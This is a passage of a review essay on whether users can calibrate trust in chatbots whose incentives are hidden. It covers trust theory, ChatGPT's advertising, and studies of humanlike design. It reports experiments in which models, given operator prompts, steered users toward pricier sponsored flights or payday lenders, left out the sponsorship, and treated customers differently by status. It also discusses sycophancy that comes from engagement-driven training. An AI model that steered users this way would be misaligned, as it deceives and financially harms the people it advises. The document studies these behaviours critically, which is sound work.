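# Can users calibrate trust in chatbots whose incentives are hidden? The evidence on humanlike design, undisclosed sponsors and interface remedies

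## What calibrated trust is, and why hidden incentives make it hard

Trust calibration is how closely people's trust in a system matches its trustworthiness. Engineers and psychologists have long studied it in cockpits, on ships and in factories, where too much trust in a machine can cause an accident and too little can leave a good machine underused. The same problem now arises with chatbots, which answer questions in ordinary language using a large language model, a statistical model of very large amounts of text. People ask chatbots which laptop to buy, where to stay in Lisbon, and what to do about a rash or a pension.

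A chatbot's answer can also serve somebody other than the user. An advertiser may have paid for a mention, the business that runs the chatbot may earn more from one product than from another, and the company that built it may want the user to keep chatting. Such a goal is a hidden incentive when the user hasn't been told about it. Steering means wording or selecting answers to move the user toward that goal.

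Researchers disagree about how much this endangers users and what would help. Some blame humanlike design, such as a name, a warm tone or small talk, for unwarranted trust in chatbots, while others think that people respond mainly to what a chatbot says. They also disagree about whether users can notice a secret sponsor at all, and whether a label would protect users or the duty should fall on the companies. All these arguments depend on what it would mean to trust a chatbot to the right degree, and "trust" has several meanings.

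### Trust and reliance

The usual starting point is *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. The agent can be a person or a machine. The review distinguishes trust from reliance, which is behaviour and, with a chatbot, means acting on its advice. This distinction comes from a model in social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. A pilot may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it. Shoppers who half distrust a chatbot may still buy the first kettle it suggests because comparing kettles themselves would take too long.

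Calibration here means how closely a person's trust matches what the machine can do. Over-trust exceeds the machine's capabilities, distrust falls short of them, and both do damage. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

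Two other terms from the same review matter even more for chatbots than for ships. Resolution is how sharply a person's trust separates capable machines from incapable ones. When it is poor, large differences between machines produce only small differences in trust. More recent work tends to call this discrimination, the ability to trust good advice more than bad advice. Specificity is whether a person trusts a particular function at a particular moment or the machine as a whole. It matters because a chatbot may give sound advice on grammar and slanted advice on hotels, and it may have gained a sponsor since last week. Calibrated trust in a chatbot is therefore a demanding standard, because it has to match how good this assistant's advice on this question is for the user.

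### What a hidden incentive damages

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) sorts the reasons for trusting an adviser into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within some domain. Benevolence is the adviser's perceived wish to do good to the person who trusts them, "aside from an egocentric profit motive". Integrity is adherence to principles that person finds acceptable, so an adviser who seeks profit at all costs lacks it unless the person accepts that principle.

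The three can vary separately. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a mentor at work who knows the company thoroughly and is known for honesty, but feels no particular attachment to the employee. If the employee confides a mistake, this mentor may use it in whatever way helps the company most. A kind mentor who doesn't know whom to talk to can also wreck a career.

A hidden incentive does not reduce a chatbot's ability. A chatbot that favours a sponsor's hotel may draw on more facts about hotels than any travel agent has, and the more data it has on the guest, the better it can present that hotel as the right one. The incentive undermines benevolence, because the answer serves somebody else's profit, and integrity, because nobody told the user. Consistent behaviour does not make up for this, since, as Mayer and colleagues point out, a party who always acts selfishly is perfectly predictable,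 but that gives nobody a reason to trust it.

Lee and See noted that automation has no intentions, although it embodies those of its designers, so it may seem odd to call software benevolent. For machines, they translated the three grounds for trust into performance (what the machine does), process (how it works) and purpose (why somebody built it). Purpose is the difficult one to apply to a chatbot, because the maker, the business that deploys it and an advertiser may each have their own.

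*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) turned this into an argument about when trust is justified. The researchers work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, so they write from inside a developer. They argue that users trust both the assistant and the people who made it. Each needs competence, the skill to do what it is supposed to do, and alignment with the user's values and interests, which in their usage covers both integrity and benevolence. An assistant deserves trust only if it has both competence and alignment, and it can have both only if its developers have the skill and the motives to build it that way. But developers also have to make money, and that goal may compete with the user's. In the paper's example, a user thinks of the assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit the user's tastes, but its designers have built it to favour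 airlines and hotels that pay for access to the user.

Some philosophers reply that trust in a machine is a category mistake, since a machine has no motives or commitments and people can only rely on it. Manzini and colleagues answer that trust can pass through the machine to the people behind it, and that users experience the relationship as one of trust and can be harmed in it. The philosophical work they review raises a more difficult objection. It holds that when the other party may have competing interests, people should base the relationship on assurances such as professional rules, certificates and law, not on trust. If that is right, users should not have to estimate how much a sponsored adviser deserves to be believed. The objection is serious, but it leaves open what people should do when they are already receiving advice and those assurances are missing.

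A chatbot with a hidden incentive can also give good advice, since the sponsor's hotel is sometimes the best one. Users over-trust the chatbot when its advice is worse than they suppose, and measuring how often that happens requires experiments.

Most experiments on trust in AI, however, test ability alone. Manzini and colleagues remark that laboratory studies tend to examine the technical system and its functions separately from the people who developed it. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, describe a related shift in the concept of trust. When the trusted party is a machine, expectations about performance and reliability replace expectations about intentions. That was adequate for the factory controller, which had no commercial aims. Gulati and Oliver propose regarding chatbots as skilled salespeople whose objectives are set by the deploying organisation. Their short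 position paper reports no experiment of its own, but the comparison is useful because people judge salespeople by their motives as well as their product knowledge.

### Right on average and wrong about every assistant

Suppose users cannot tell which of a hundred assistants have a sponsor. Eighty are honest and give advice that is right for the user 90% of the time. The other twenty are steered by sponsors, and their advice is right for the user 40% of the time. Across all hundred, the advice is right 80% of the time, so a sensible user trusts every assistant at 80%, which is too low for the honest ones and too high for the steered ones.

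| Trust in honest assistants | Trust in steered assistants | Average trust | Mean error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 16 |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 28 |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 10 |
| 85% | 60% | 80% | 8 |
| 90% | 40% | 80% | 0 |

This user's trust is exactly right on average but wrong for each of the hundred assistants. It is 40 points too high for each steered assistant and 10 points too low for each honest one, a mean error of 16 points. Suppose a warning then lowers the user's trust in every assistant to 60%. The error on steered assistants halves to 20 points, so a study that looked only at bad advice would find the warning successful. But the error on honest assistants triples to 30 points, and the mean error rises to 28.

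Trusting every assistant at 90% lowers the mean error to 10, because the eighty honest assistants outweigh the twenty steered ones, whose users are then 50 points out. Squaring the errors before averaging them gives large misses more weight, and the result is 400 for trust at 80%, 500 at 90% and 800 at 60%. No single level of trust brings either measure to zero, but telling the assistants apart does. A user who manages this only halfway, with 85% trust in the honest assistants and 60% in the steered ones, has the same average trust as one who trusts them all at 80%, but half the mean error. An experimenter who recorded only average trust would see no change. Calibrated trust therefore needs discrimination, which a remedy that moves everybody's trust up or down together does not provide.

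Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used two measures of how well people judge whether answers are correct. To measure calibration error, they grouped judgments by stated confidence and compared the confidence in each group with the share of answers that were correct. To measure discrimination, they computed the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The user who trusts every assistant at 80% has a calibration error of zero if 80% of the answers are correct, but a discrimination score of only 0.5.

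In the first experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, 122 people in the United States each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with its explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. On multiple-choice questions they mostly overrated the model. Their discrimination, or ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, was 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the model's internal confidence, which participants never saw. In a second experiment, longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. Selecting the cases in which the wording ("I am not sure", "I am sure") matched the model's internal confidence partly corrected both the overrating and the poor discrimination.

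The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all now old, and the participants judged only ability. The remedy probably would not work when a chatbot steers users toward a sponsor. It worked because the model had a usable signal of its own likely errors and the wording conveyed that signal to users. A recommendation for a sponsor's hotel can be entirely accurate, with no uncertainty to report.

Even when confidence is right on average, if it separates correct answers from wrong ones poorly, using it to avoid errors means losing many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a paper on models' confidence in their own answers, gives a case in which a well-calibrated signal could cut the error rate from 25% to 5% only by discarding more than half of the valid answers. A user who tries to avoid steered advice through general suspicion faces a similar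 trade-off, because they will also reject sound advice.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, extended the distinction from beliefs to choices. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when it disagrees with their initial judgment. They then compare the person with an ideal reasoner who sees the same information, and separate two kinds of loss. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, while discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases, given how often the person follows it.

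In the example of the hundred assistants, consider only two-option questions on which the user and the assistant disagree, so exactly one of them is right. A user who always follows the assistant is right 80% of the time. One who follows the honest assistants and overrules the steered ones is right 84% of the time. Distrusting the assistant at random is much worse here than always following it. A user who follows it in a random 80% of cases, which is the ideal amount of reliance, is right only 68% of the time, and the whole shortfall is discrimination loss.

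In Guo and colleagues' comparison, however, the ideal reasoner has only the information available in the task. If nothing in that information separates a steered answer from an honest one, the best attainable score falls back to 80%, and users cannot raise it by being more careful.

### Why users learn so little from experience

A factory operator can watch a controller for a month and adjust how much to trust it, but a traveller who books through a chatbot sees the hotel it recommended and not the better one it left out. Manzini and colleagues describe an information asymmetry between users and developers about how the system works, what it optimises for and what checks the developers have made.

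Users can be very slow to learn that an assistant is steered. Most hotels are tolerable and few guests compare, so suppose that users are pleased with 85% of what honest assistants recommend and 80% of what steered ones recommend. A user is 80% sure that an assistant is honest, but it is steered. The user makes ten bookings with the typical result, eight pleasing and two not. By Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, the user should now be 79% sure that the assistant is honest. After a hundred such bookings, the figure is still 62%. If the user could see that four of the first ten recommendations had really been right for them, the figure would fall below 1% after those ten. These numbers are again invented, but learning is slow for a general reason, which is that satisfaction is a poor guide to what else was on offer.

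Relationships between people usually correct this in time. Mayer and colleagues proposed that integrity counts most early on, when people can learn about it from third parties, and that benevolence gains weight later, as dealings with the other party provide evidence of it. The employee finds out whether the mentor will cover for a mistake. Conversation with a steered chatbot goes on providing what looks like evidence of benevolence, in the form of patient and friendly replies, and none of it bears on the sponsor. (Mayer and colleagues wrote about people in organisations and offered these as propositions for testing, so the extension to software is a guess.)

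Good performance can even mislead users. Lee and See note that people infer how a machine works from what it does, and then infer why somebody built it. After months of sound help with spreadsheets, a user may assume that a chatbot also has good intentions when it recommends hotels. Gulati and Oliver list the halo effect, in which one good trait colours the judgment of all the others, among the biases that chatbots trigger.

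Experience still gives users some evidence, such as a filthy room or a lower price on another site. Reputation and gossip, which Lee and See count among the influences on trust, may matter more with chatbots than they did in the factory, because a newspaper report about a sponsorship deal reveals the one fact that the conversation leaves out.

### How studies measure trust, and what each measure misses

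Researchers most often measure trust with questionnaires. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues asked people how much they trusted the AI system, whether they trusted its information to be correct, and whether they would trust it more than other humans. The second question is about ability, but respondents could have different kinds of trust in mind when answering the other two. Some questionnaires separate these kinds of trust. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), participants separately rated the expertise, integrity and benevolence of an adviser who had helped them plan their courses, answering items such as "How selfish was your advisor when constructing your schedule?"

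Measuring trust on separate scales can reveal differences that a single score hides. Mao, Shi and colleagues (*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, 2026) showed 270 Reddit users an assistant built into a Reddit page. When the analysis controlled for how intelligent people thought the assistant was, those who found it more humanlike also rated it as more benevolent, with no reliable difference in ability or integrity. This is a correlation, and the cause could run either way. Still, the result is relevant because benevolence is one of the two grounds for trust that a hidden incentive undermines.

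The names of trust scales can be misleading. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), a questionnaire study, found four dimensions: affective trust, competence trust, perceived risk, and a single dimension combining benevolence and integrity. The paper describes this last dimension as a belief that using the technology in a given setting is "both normal and comfortable", but a person can feel entirely comfortable with a chatbot and be mistaken about whom it serves. Any trust rating is also hard to interpret when a chatbot has a secret sponsor, because a high score may mean only that the respondent has not noticed the sponsor's influence.

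Trust games measure trust by how much money people will risk, rather than by how they rate their trust. In the version that Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used, each player received 100 points, convertible into cash, and could send any number of them to the AI. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the AI then decided how much to return. But the players knew that the AI aimed to maximise its own points, so its incentive was not hidden. The game also involved no advice, so the amount someone sent might not predict whether they would follow a chatbot's hotel recommendation.

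Choices come closest to what matters in practice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) sets out the usual scoring, which counts accepting wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting right advice as under-reliance. Better designs record people's decisions before and after the advice, so the experimenter can count how often they switched from a wrong answer to a right one and how often they kept a right answer despite wrong advice. All of this requires a known right answer, which trivia questions have. For a holiday or a mattress, the experimenter must either build a set of options in which one is plainly better or find out beforehand what each participant wants. It is also hard to tell from a choice why someone made it. People may take the sponsored product because it was cheap or came first, and only a comparison with people who had a neutral assistant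 can separate those cases from steering.

Studies of persuasion instead measure belief change by asking for people's opinions before and after the conversation. This method detects influence that people would deny or not notice. It cannot by itself distinguish over-trust from learning, because a good argument should also change minds. Researchers can learn more by comparing how far sound advice and slanted advice shift the opinions of similar people.

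## The incentives behind chatbot answers in 2026

How far a user should trust a chatbot depends on what shapes its answers besides the user's question. A company can put a labelled ad beside the answer, or it can promote a sponsor's product inside the answer. A business that runs a chatbot on another company's model can give it instructions that users never see. A developer can also train or design its chatbot to encourage long conversations and return visits. The largest chatbot now routinely shows labelled ads. The evidence here for the other three influences consists mostly of laboratory tests and what companies stand to gain.

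### Labelled ads beside the answer

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the test covered logged-in adults on the free plan and Go, which costs $8 a month in the US. More expensive plans, and those for businesses and schools, had no ads. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* describes the first advertisers as a select group of brands committing at least $200,000 each.

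By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns on ChatGPT. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* puts the total at 89 countries and ChatGPT's audience at more than 1.2 billion people a week. (The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83 countries, but adding 26 to its September figure of 63 makes 89.) Plus, Pro and Enterprise subscribers still see no ads, as The News International's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to more countries* (2026) confirms.

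ChatGPT's ads are chosen based on the topic of the conversation, earlier chats and the user's interactions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now shows ads to free and Go users*. Advertisers describe in ordinary language the kinds of conversation they want to appear in. The search-marketing firm SE Ranking tested 50,000 prompts in 20 categories, and Kitson (2026), in *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*, reports that ads appeared for 25% to 30% of commercial queries. About 14% of the ads did not fit the subject of the chat. Google's AI Mode, which answers searches in conversational form, showed ads about as often as ChatGPT. Microsoft's Copilot carried ads before ChatGPT did.

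According to its help page, OpenAI bans political ads and shows no ads near conversations about health, mental health or politics. It also shows none to users it identifies as minors. People on the free plan can opt out of ads, but they then get fewer free messages a day.

*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), an analysis for the Brookings Institution published in October, examines who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans. For an audit of ChatGPT's ads published in August, Friedler, Lurie, Metaxa and Ro Encarnación created 91 simulated accounts representing people of different incomes and ethnic groups, held more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. That is fewer than three ads per hundred conversations, far below SE Ranking's rate, probably because SE Ranking's figure covers only commercial queries.

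Accounts from lower-income neighbourhoods were more likely to receive ads. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* gives an odds ratio of 0.98 for each additional $1,000 of median household income. If that ratio holds across incomes, the odds for an account from a neighbourhood that is $50,000 richer are 0.36 times as high. The audit does not show that OpenAI targets poorer people, because differences in what the accounts talked about, or in which audiences advertisers wanted, could produce the same pattern. The researchers found no significant link with race, though they considered their sample too small to rule one out.

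They also found that the ads were clearly separate from the text of the answers, which supports OpenAI's statement in an August post that ads are "always clearly labeled and separate from ChatGPT's answers". OpenAI also promises that advertising does not influence the answers, but this is much harder to check because users can't tell from an ad's label whether the answer above it favors the same company.

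*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, objects that without access to the training data or the later fine-tuning, users cannot audit whether somebody has subtly adjusted the answers to favour a product. The Next Web's *OpenAI is bringing ChatGPT ads to 31 European countries* likewise treats the company's privacy claims as stated principles, because OpenAI published no figures to support them. None of this is evidence that OpenAI has broken its promise. Outsiders could test for a crude breach by asking the same questions before and after a company starts to advertise, or on accounts with and without ads. Both comparisons could miss a slight bias, or one that affected every account equally.

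In *Claude is a space to think*, from February 2026, Anthropic makes a broader promise to keep its chatbot Claude free of ads, including sponsored links next to conversations. A news summary, *Anthropic Pledges To Keep Claude Ad-free*, adds that the pledge also rules out advertiser influence on answers and product placements that users did not request. Users have to take this pledge on trust too, although a company with no advertisers has less to gain from breaking it.

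### Sponsors inside the answer

Putting the ad into the answer itself is technically easy. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) prompted language models to include personalised ads in their replies, and performance fell by only about 2% on certain benchmarks. Users would therefore be unlikely to detect such a system from poor answers. This was a research chatbot, however, and both OpenAI and Anthropic say they do not sell influence over answers.

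Some existing features come close to mixing ads with answers. ChatGPT users can send an ad to the chatbot with a button called "Ask ChatGPT" and ask about the product. The answer is then about the sponsor's product, though the user has seen the ad and chosen to discuss it. The News International reports that OpenAI has begun testing "branded AI representatives" with selected US marketers. A representative that openly speaks for a brand has no hidden incentive, but whether users see it that way will depend largely on how easily they can tell it apart from ChatGPT.

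Shopping in a chatbot also combines advice with sales. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* notes that people can buy goods from participating merchants, including Etsy and Walmart, without leaving the chat. This does not by itself show that ChatGPT prefers those merchants. Ads can also reach a chatbot through the software that connects AI agents to other services. *Ads for Agents* (2026) measures servers of this kind that deliver ads. A chatbot's maker could keep its own promise and still pass on commercial material from such a server.

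Critics at NYU doubt that advertisers will settle for a labelled box when ChatGPT's appeal lies in the conversation. They may be right about where the pressure will come from, but this is a forecast. Sponsored recommendations can be woven into a chatbot's answers, as has been demonstrated, but the public record so far does not show that they are sold in ChatGPT or Claude.

### Instructions that the user cannot see

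Many companies build chatbots on models rented from a developer. The company, or operator, writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The operator may instruct the model to be polite, discuss only travel, or favour certain hotels. Users normally don't see any of these instructions.

Operators' chatbots are common where people spend money. Expedia, Booking.com and Trip.com have travel assistants, and Amazon has a shopping assistant called Rufus. Such assistants recommend products on their own platforms, an interest that many users can guess. But users cannot tell from the conversation whether an assistant also favours products that earn the platform a higher commission. A developer's promise about ads in its own app may not help them, because a travel site can build on the same model and write its own instructions.

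Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how models respond to instructions of this kind. They distinguished seven conflicts between a user's interests and a company's. An assistant may recommend a sponsor's expensive product over an equally good cheap one, or interrupt a purchase to suggest a sponsor's alternative. When comparing products, it may praise the sponsor's product with lies or flowery language, hide its flaws, or fail to disclose the sponsorship. It may also send the user to a paid service for a task it could do itself, or recommend a sponsor whose service would probably harm the user.

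Each of these seven conflicts breaks at least one of the maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in a cooperative conversation try to be truthful, sufficiently informative, relevant and clear. The scheme is useful because only one of the conflicts involves false statements, while the rest can arise in answers where every sentence is accurate.

The tests covered 23 models from seven families, among them GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In most tests, the model played an assistant on a flight-booking site, and the system prompt named three randomly chosen airlines as sponsors. One version of the prompt read "Try to guide customers towards purchasing flights from our sponsoring partners". The published rates therefore show how far models comply when an operator asks them to favour sponsors, not how often ChatGPT, Grok or any other current consumer product steers its users.

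A customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day, and the model could choose between two flights. The sponsored one cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $699. (Wu and colleagues describe the sponsored flight as almost twice as expensive, but with these ranges it could cost 1.7 to 3 times as much.) The prompt also mentioned the customer's circumstances, such as working as a neurosurgeon or in fast food. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, type of customer and level of reasoning (whether the model worked through the problem before answering).

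Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight in 83% of cases, and 18 of the 23 models did so more than half the time. In a second experiment, the customer had already asked to book a specific flight with a non-sponsoring airline, and the researchers counted how often the model brought up a sponsored one anyway. In a third, a person in serious financial trouble asked for advice from a model whose system prompt promoted payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost.

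| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight (average) | Raised a sponsored flight unasked | Left out the sponsorship when raising it | Suggested a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 35–38% | at least 60% |
| GPT 5.1 | 50% | 81–94% | 81–99% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 66–93% | 65–74% | at least 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 56–90% | 95–100% | 0–1% |

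The ranges cover different customers and levels of reasoning. Wu and colleagues highlight a rate of 94% for GPT 5.1, but that is its highest, recorded with a low-income customer and reasoning switched on. Its average is 88%. The paper's figures for Claude 4.5 Opus conflict, with 28% to 50% in the text and 56% to 90% in the table.

The researchers chose wording that encouraged sponsored recommendations without strictly requiring them, and they argue that a model's behaviour then reflects its own default stance. This is a fair way to compare models, which behaved very differently under the same instructions. But a model that follows a mild request from its operator is still following instructions, and operators have many legitimate reasons to want models to follow such requests.

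The payday loan recommendations are harder to excuse as obedience, because the system prompt asked for promotion only when "necessary for the user's benefit". Nine of the ten models tested still recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did, so models can refuse. In a milder test with the same condition, models acting as study assistants received a maths problem and a request to promote services such as Chegg where the student needed them. Every model solved the problem every time, but Grok 4.1 Fast also promoted the service in 47% of its answers, Gemini 3 Pro in 39%, Claude 4.5 Opus in 25% and GPT 5.1 in none.

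For a user trying to judge an assistant, its omissions matter more than its recommendations. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about cost, duration or stopovers in the second experiment, so checking the facts would not have exposed the steering. When models mentioned a sponsored flight, they omitted its price in 21% of cases on average and its sponsorship in 65%. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the expensive flight less often than the other three models in the table but left out the sponsorship almost every time, which shows that an assistant can treat users comparatively well and still withhold the information they need to judge it.

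Steering also varied with the customer. Across all models, the sponsored flight received 64% of recommendations to people with high-status jobs and 49% of those to people in less privileged circumstances. (ChatGPT's labelled ads reached poorer accounts more often, but those ads appear beside answers, not as recommendations within them.) Reasoning widened the gap, because it raised sponsored recommendations to privileged customers by about 17 points and tended to lower them for the others. A reviewer who finds an assistant honest may therefore learn little about how it treats other people.

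To see what drove the choices, Wu and colleagues told the models the customer's wealth, from $400 to $200,000, and the commission, which was 1%, 10% or 20% of the fare. They then fitted this equation for each model:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (c − s) / w + γ × r × s

Here s is the price of the sponsored flight, c the price of the cheaper one, w the customer's wealth and r the commission rate. The parameter α is the model's lean toward the sponsor before accounting for the customer's extra cost or the commission. β measures how strongly that extra cost, relative to the customer's wealth, reduces the model's tendency to recommend the sponsor, and γ measures how strongly the commission increases it. Most models had a moderate to high α and responded to the customer's costs, but responded inconsistently to the commission. Perhaps the instruction to favour sponsors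 influenced them much more than the size of the commission did. The researchers caution, though, that models already recommending the sponsor most of the time had little room to respond to a higher commission.

Models sometimes recommended sponsored flights that customers could not afford. On average, they did so 21% of the time when the customer could afford only the cheaper flight and 31.5% of the time when the customer could afford neither.

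Operators can change much of this behaviour with a one-sentence instruction. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsor less. GPT 5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more, often over 90% of the time, even when the instruction put the customer first. Rewording the original request to favour sponsors made no significant difference. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) has since reproduced the experiments on twelve models and tested a remedy that users can apply.

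Price was the only large difference between the flights, so the tests provide little evidence about choices in which a sponsor's product is better in some respects and worse in others. The tests also covered only prompting. A company could instead reward the model during training for favoring a sponsor, which would leave no instruction for anyone to find.

### Time spent and return visits

Training can serve a company's interests even without a sponsor. Developers adjust a model by rewarding some responses over others, and they can compare versions of a chatbot by watching what users do. If a developer keeps whichever version brings people back more often, it keeps the behaviors that brought them back. Some of those will be good, such as clear and correct answers. Others may include sycophancy (flattery or agreement at the expense of good advice) or ending every reply with a question that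 invites the user to continue. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the system prompt would not reveal it.

Advertising strengthens the motive, because longer and more frequent conversations give a company more places to show ads. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by 31 August the ad business was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, while ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, which is less than a dollar a year per user. Revenue could grow through more advertisers, higher prices, more ads per conversation or more conversation. OpenAI already ties the amount of use to advertising by giving free users fewer daily messages if they refuse ads.

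Anthropic used this argument to explain why Claude has no ads. *Anthropic Pledges To Keep Claude Ad-free* reports the company's claim that advertising would create incentives to optimise for engagement and time spent over usefulness. Anthropic had its own reasons to stress the point, because it was advertising against its rival at the time, in a campaign with scenes titled "Betrayal" and "Deception". Subscriptions do not remove the incentive, because people cancel services they stop using. A company that relies on monthly fees therefore also wants users to return, even if each extra hour of use costs it money.

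Wu and colleagues point out, however, that a platform's survival often depends on whether people find it helpful, and that users who dislike its ads may turn against the whole service. A company that wants to keep its users therefore has some reason to give good advice. The strength of that reason depends on whether users can recognise good advice. In the earlier hotel-booking example, steered assistants pleased their users almost as often as honest ones, so steering would lose a company few return visits. A company may even gain return visits by giving the wrong answer when the best advice is unwelcome, such as advice to buy nothing.

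The growth of advertising is evidence that companies have a motive to prolong conversations, but not that OpenAI or any other company has trained a chatbot to do so. That evidence would have to come from the goals a company sets in training and the measurements it uses to choose between versions, or from experiments that compare versions on both the quality of their advice and how often people return.

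## The view that humanlike chatbots are trusted too much

A company that wants people to come back has a reason to make its chatbot pleasant to talk to. Chatbots commonly call themselves "I", write informally and express sympathy, and some speak aloud. Ball (2026), in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, observes that developers design most models to seem as human as possible, and that the question of how to deal with these models now arises in professional life as well as in inappropriate personal relationships.

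People who hold this view argue that humanlike features raise trust without improving the advice. They can now add that training a model to sound warm makes its answers worse, so trust could rise while quality falls. The psychology behind the view is decades old, but most of the evidence about modern chatbots dates from 2024 or later.

### How friendliness could pass for good intentions

People apply social rules to machines even when they know they are machines. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviews experiments in which participants stereotyped computers by gender, were polite to them and returned their favours. In the politeness experiments, people rated a computer more favourably when that same computer asked for the rating than when a different one did. Participants also thought that a television set labelled a "specialist" provided better content than one labelled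 a "generalist". Nass and Moon called such behaviour mindless, meaning that a social cue triggers a habit before people consider whether it suits a machine.

*On seeing human* (2007), by the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo, offers a theory of when people attribute a mind to something. Anthropomorphism, in their definition, includes crediting nonhuman things with intentions and emotions. Epley and his colleagues expect people to do this more when knowledge about humans comes readily to mind and seems to apply. Eyes or a voice can prompt this, according to Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, an account of Epley's work. They also expect it more when people want company, or want to understand and predict what something will do. Waytz explores this last motive further in *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*. Chatbots fit the theory well, because they converse in ordinary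 language, are available at any hour and work in ways few users understand.

Nass and Moon expressly rejected anthropomorphism as an explanation of their results, and the two accounts make different predictions. If the habit is mindless, a friendly tone could raise trust even in people who sincerely say that the chatbot is nothing like a person. Reminding them that they are talking to software would do little, because they already know it. If trust depends on seeing a mind in the chatbot, however, people who find it more humanlike should trust it more, and a questionnaire should detect this. A voice might raise trust through either route. A researcher interviewed in LSE's *Should we trust the voice of AI* explains that people instinctively bring the habits of human conversation to anything that sounds human, even when they know it is a machine.

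Politeness towards chatbots would matter little on its own, but people who anthropomorphise a chatbot also attribute intentions to it, and so may judge it to be benevolent. A human adviser who listens patiently and remembers a client's worries has given that client time and attention, which is some evidence of goodwill. A chatbot can easily do the same for every user, so its behaviour is weaker evidence.

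Suppose, as in the earlier hotel example, that a user is 80% sure an assistant is honest. If honest and steered assistants are equally friendly, a friendly conversation is no evidence either way, and the user should remain 80% sure. But suppose the user judges friendliness as they would in a person, and assumes that an honest adviser is twice as likely to be friendly as a steered one. By Bayes' rule, one friendly conversation then raises their confidence to 89%, and a second raises it to 94%. The numbers are invented, but the error would arise wherever people apply to chatbots a rule that works reasonably well with human advisers.

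Humanlike design could also draw attention away from the company behind the chatbot. In *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, Sundar and Nass (2000) asked whether people who treat computers socially are responding to the machine itself or to an unseen programmer. Users who respond to the chatbot itself may have less reason to wonder who paid for the answer than users who picture the company behind it.

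### What humanlike features do to trust

A voice can make the same words seem more accurate. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn et al., 2024), 2,165 American adults asked a mock chatbot twenty set questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone received the same prepared answers, but about half also heard a synthetic voice read them aloud. Each answer began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

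Participants who heard the voice rated the system as more humanlike and its answers as slightly more accurate. The published coefficient for accuracy is 0.1, which means the voice multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.2 if the two conditions were coded as +1 and −1, as is usual. The voice did not change how trustworthy participants rated the system overall, or how likely they were to say they would check the answers elsewhere.

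The word "I" had less effect than the voice. It made answers about medication seem more accurate and less risky to rely on, but had the opposite effect on answers about careers. It did not make the system seem more humanlike, so these effects, if real, fit the mindless account better than the attribution of a mind. The evidence for them may be weaker than it looks, because the standard errors in the paper's analysis of accuracy are several times smaller than those in its analysis of perceived risk, although the participants and design were the same. If the larger errors are closer to correct, the effect of the voice remains fairly secure, at about three standard errors from zero, but the effects of "I" become marginal. The paper nonetheless recommends that designers consider alternatives to "I", though whether removing humanlike wording helps people judge advice is a separate question.

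Every group received the same answers, so the voice raised trust without giving people better evidence, as the mechanism predicts. This does not show over-trust, because the researchers did not compare the ratings with the accuracy of the answers. If people who only read the answers were too sceptical, the voice may have brought ratings closer to the answers' actual accuracy.

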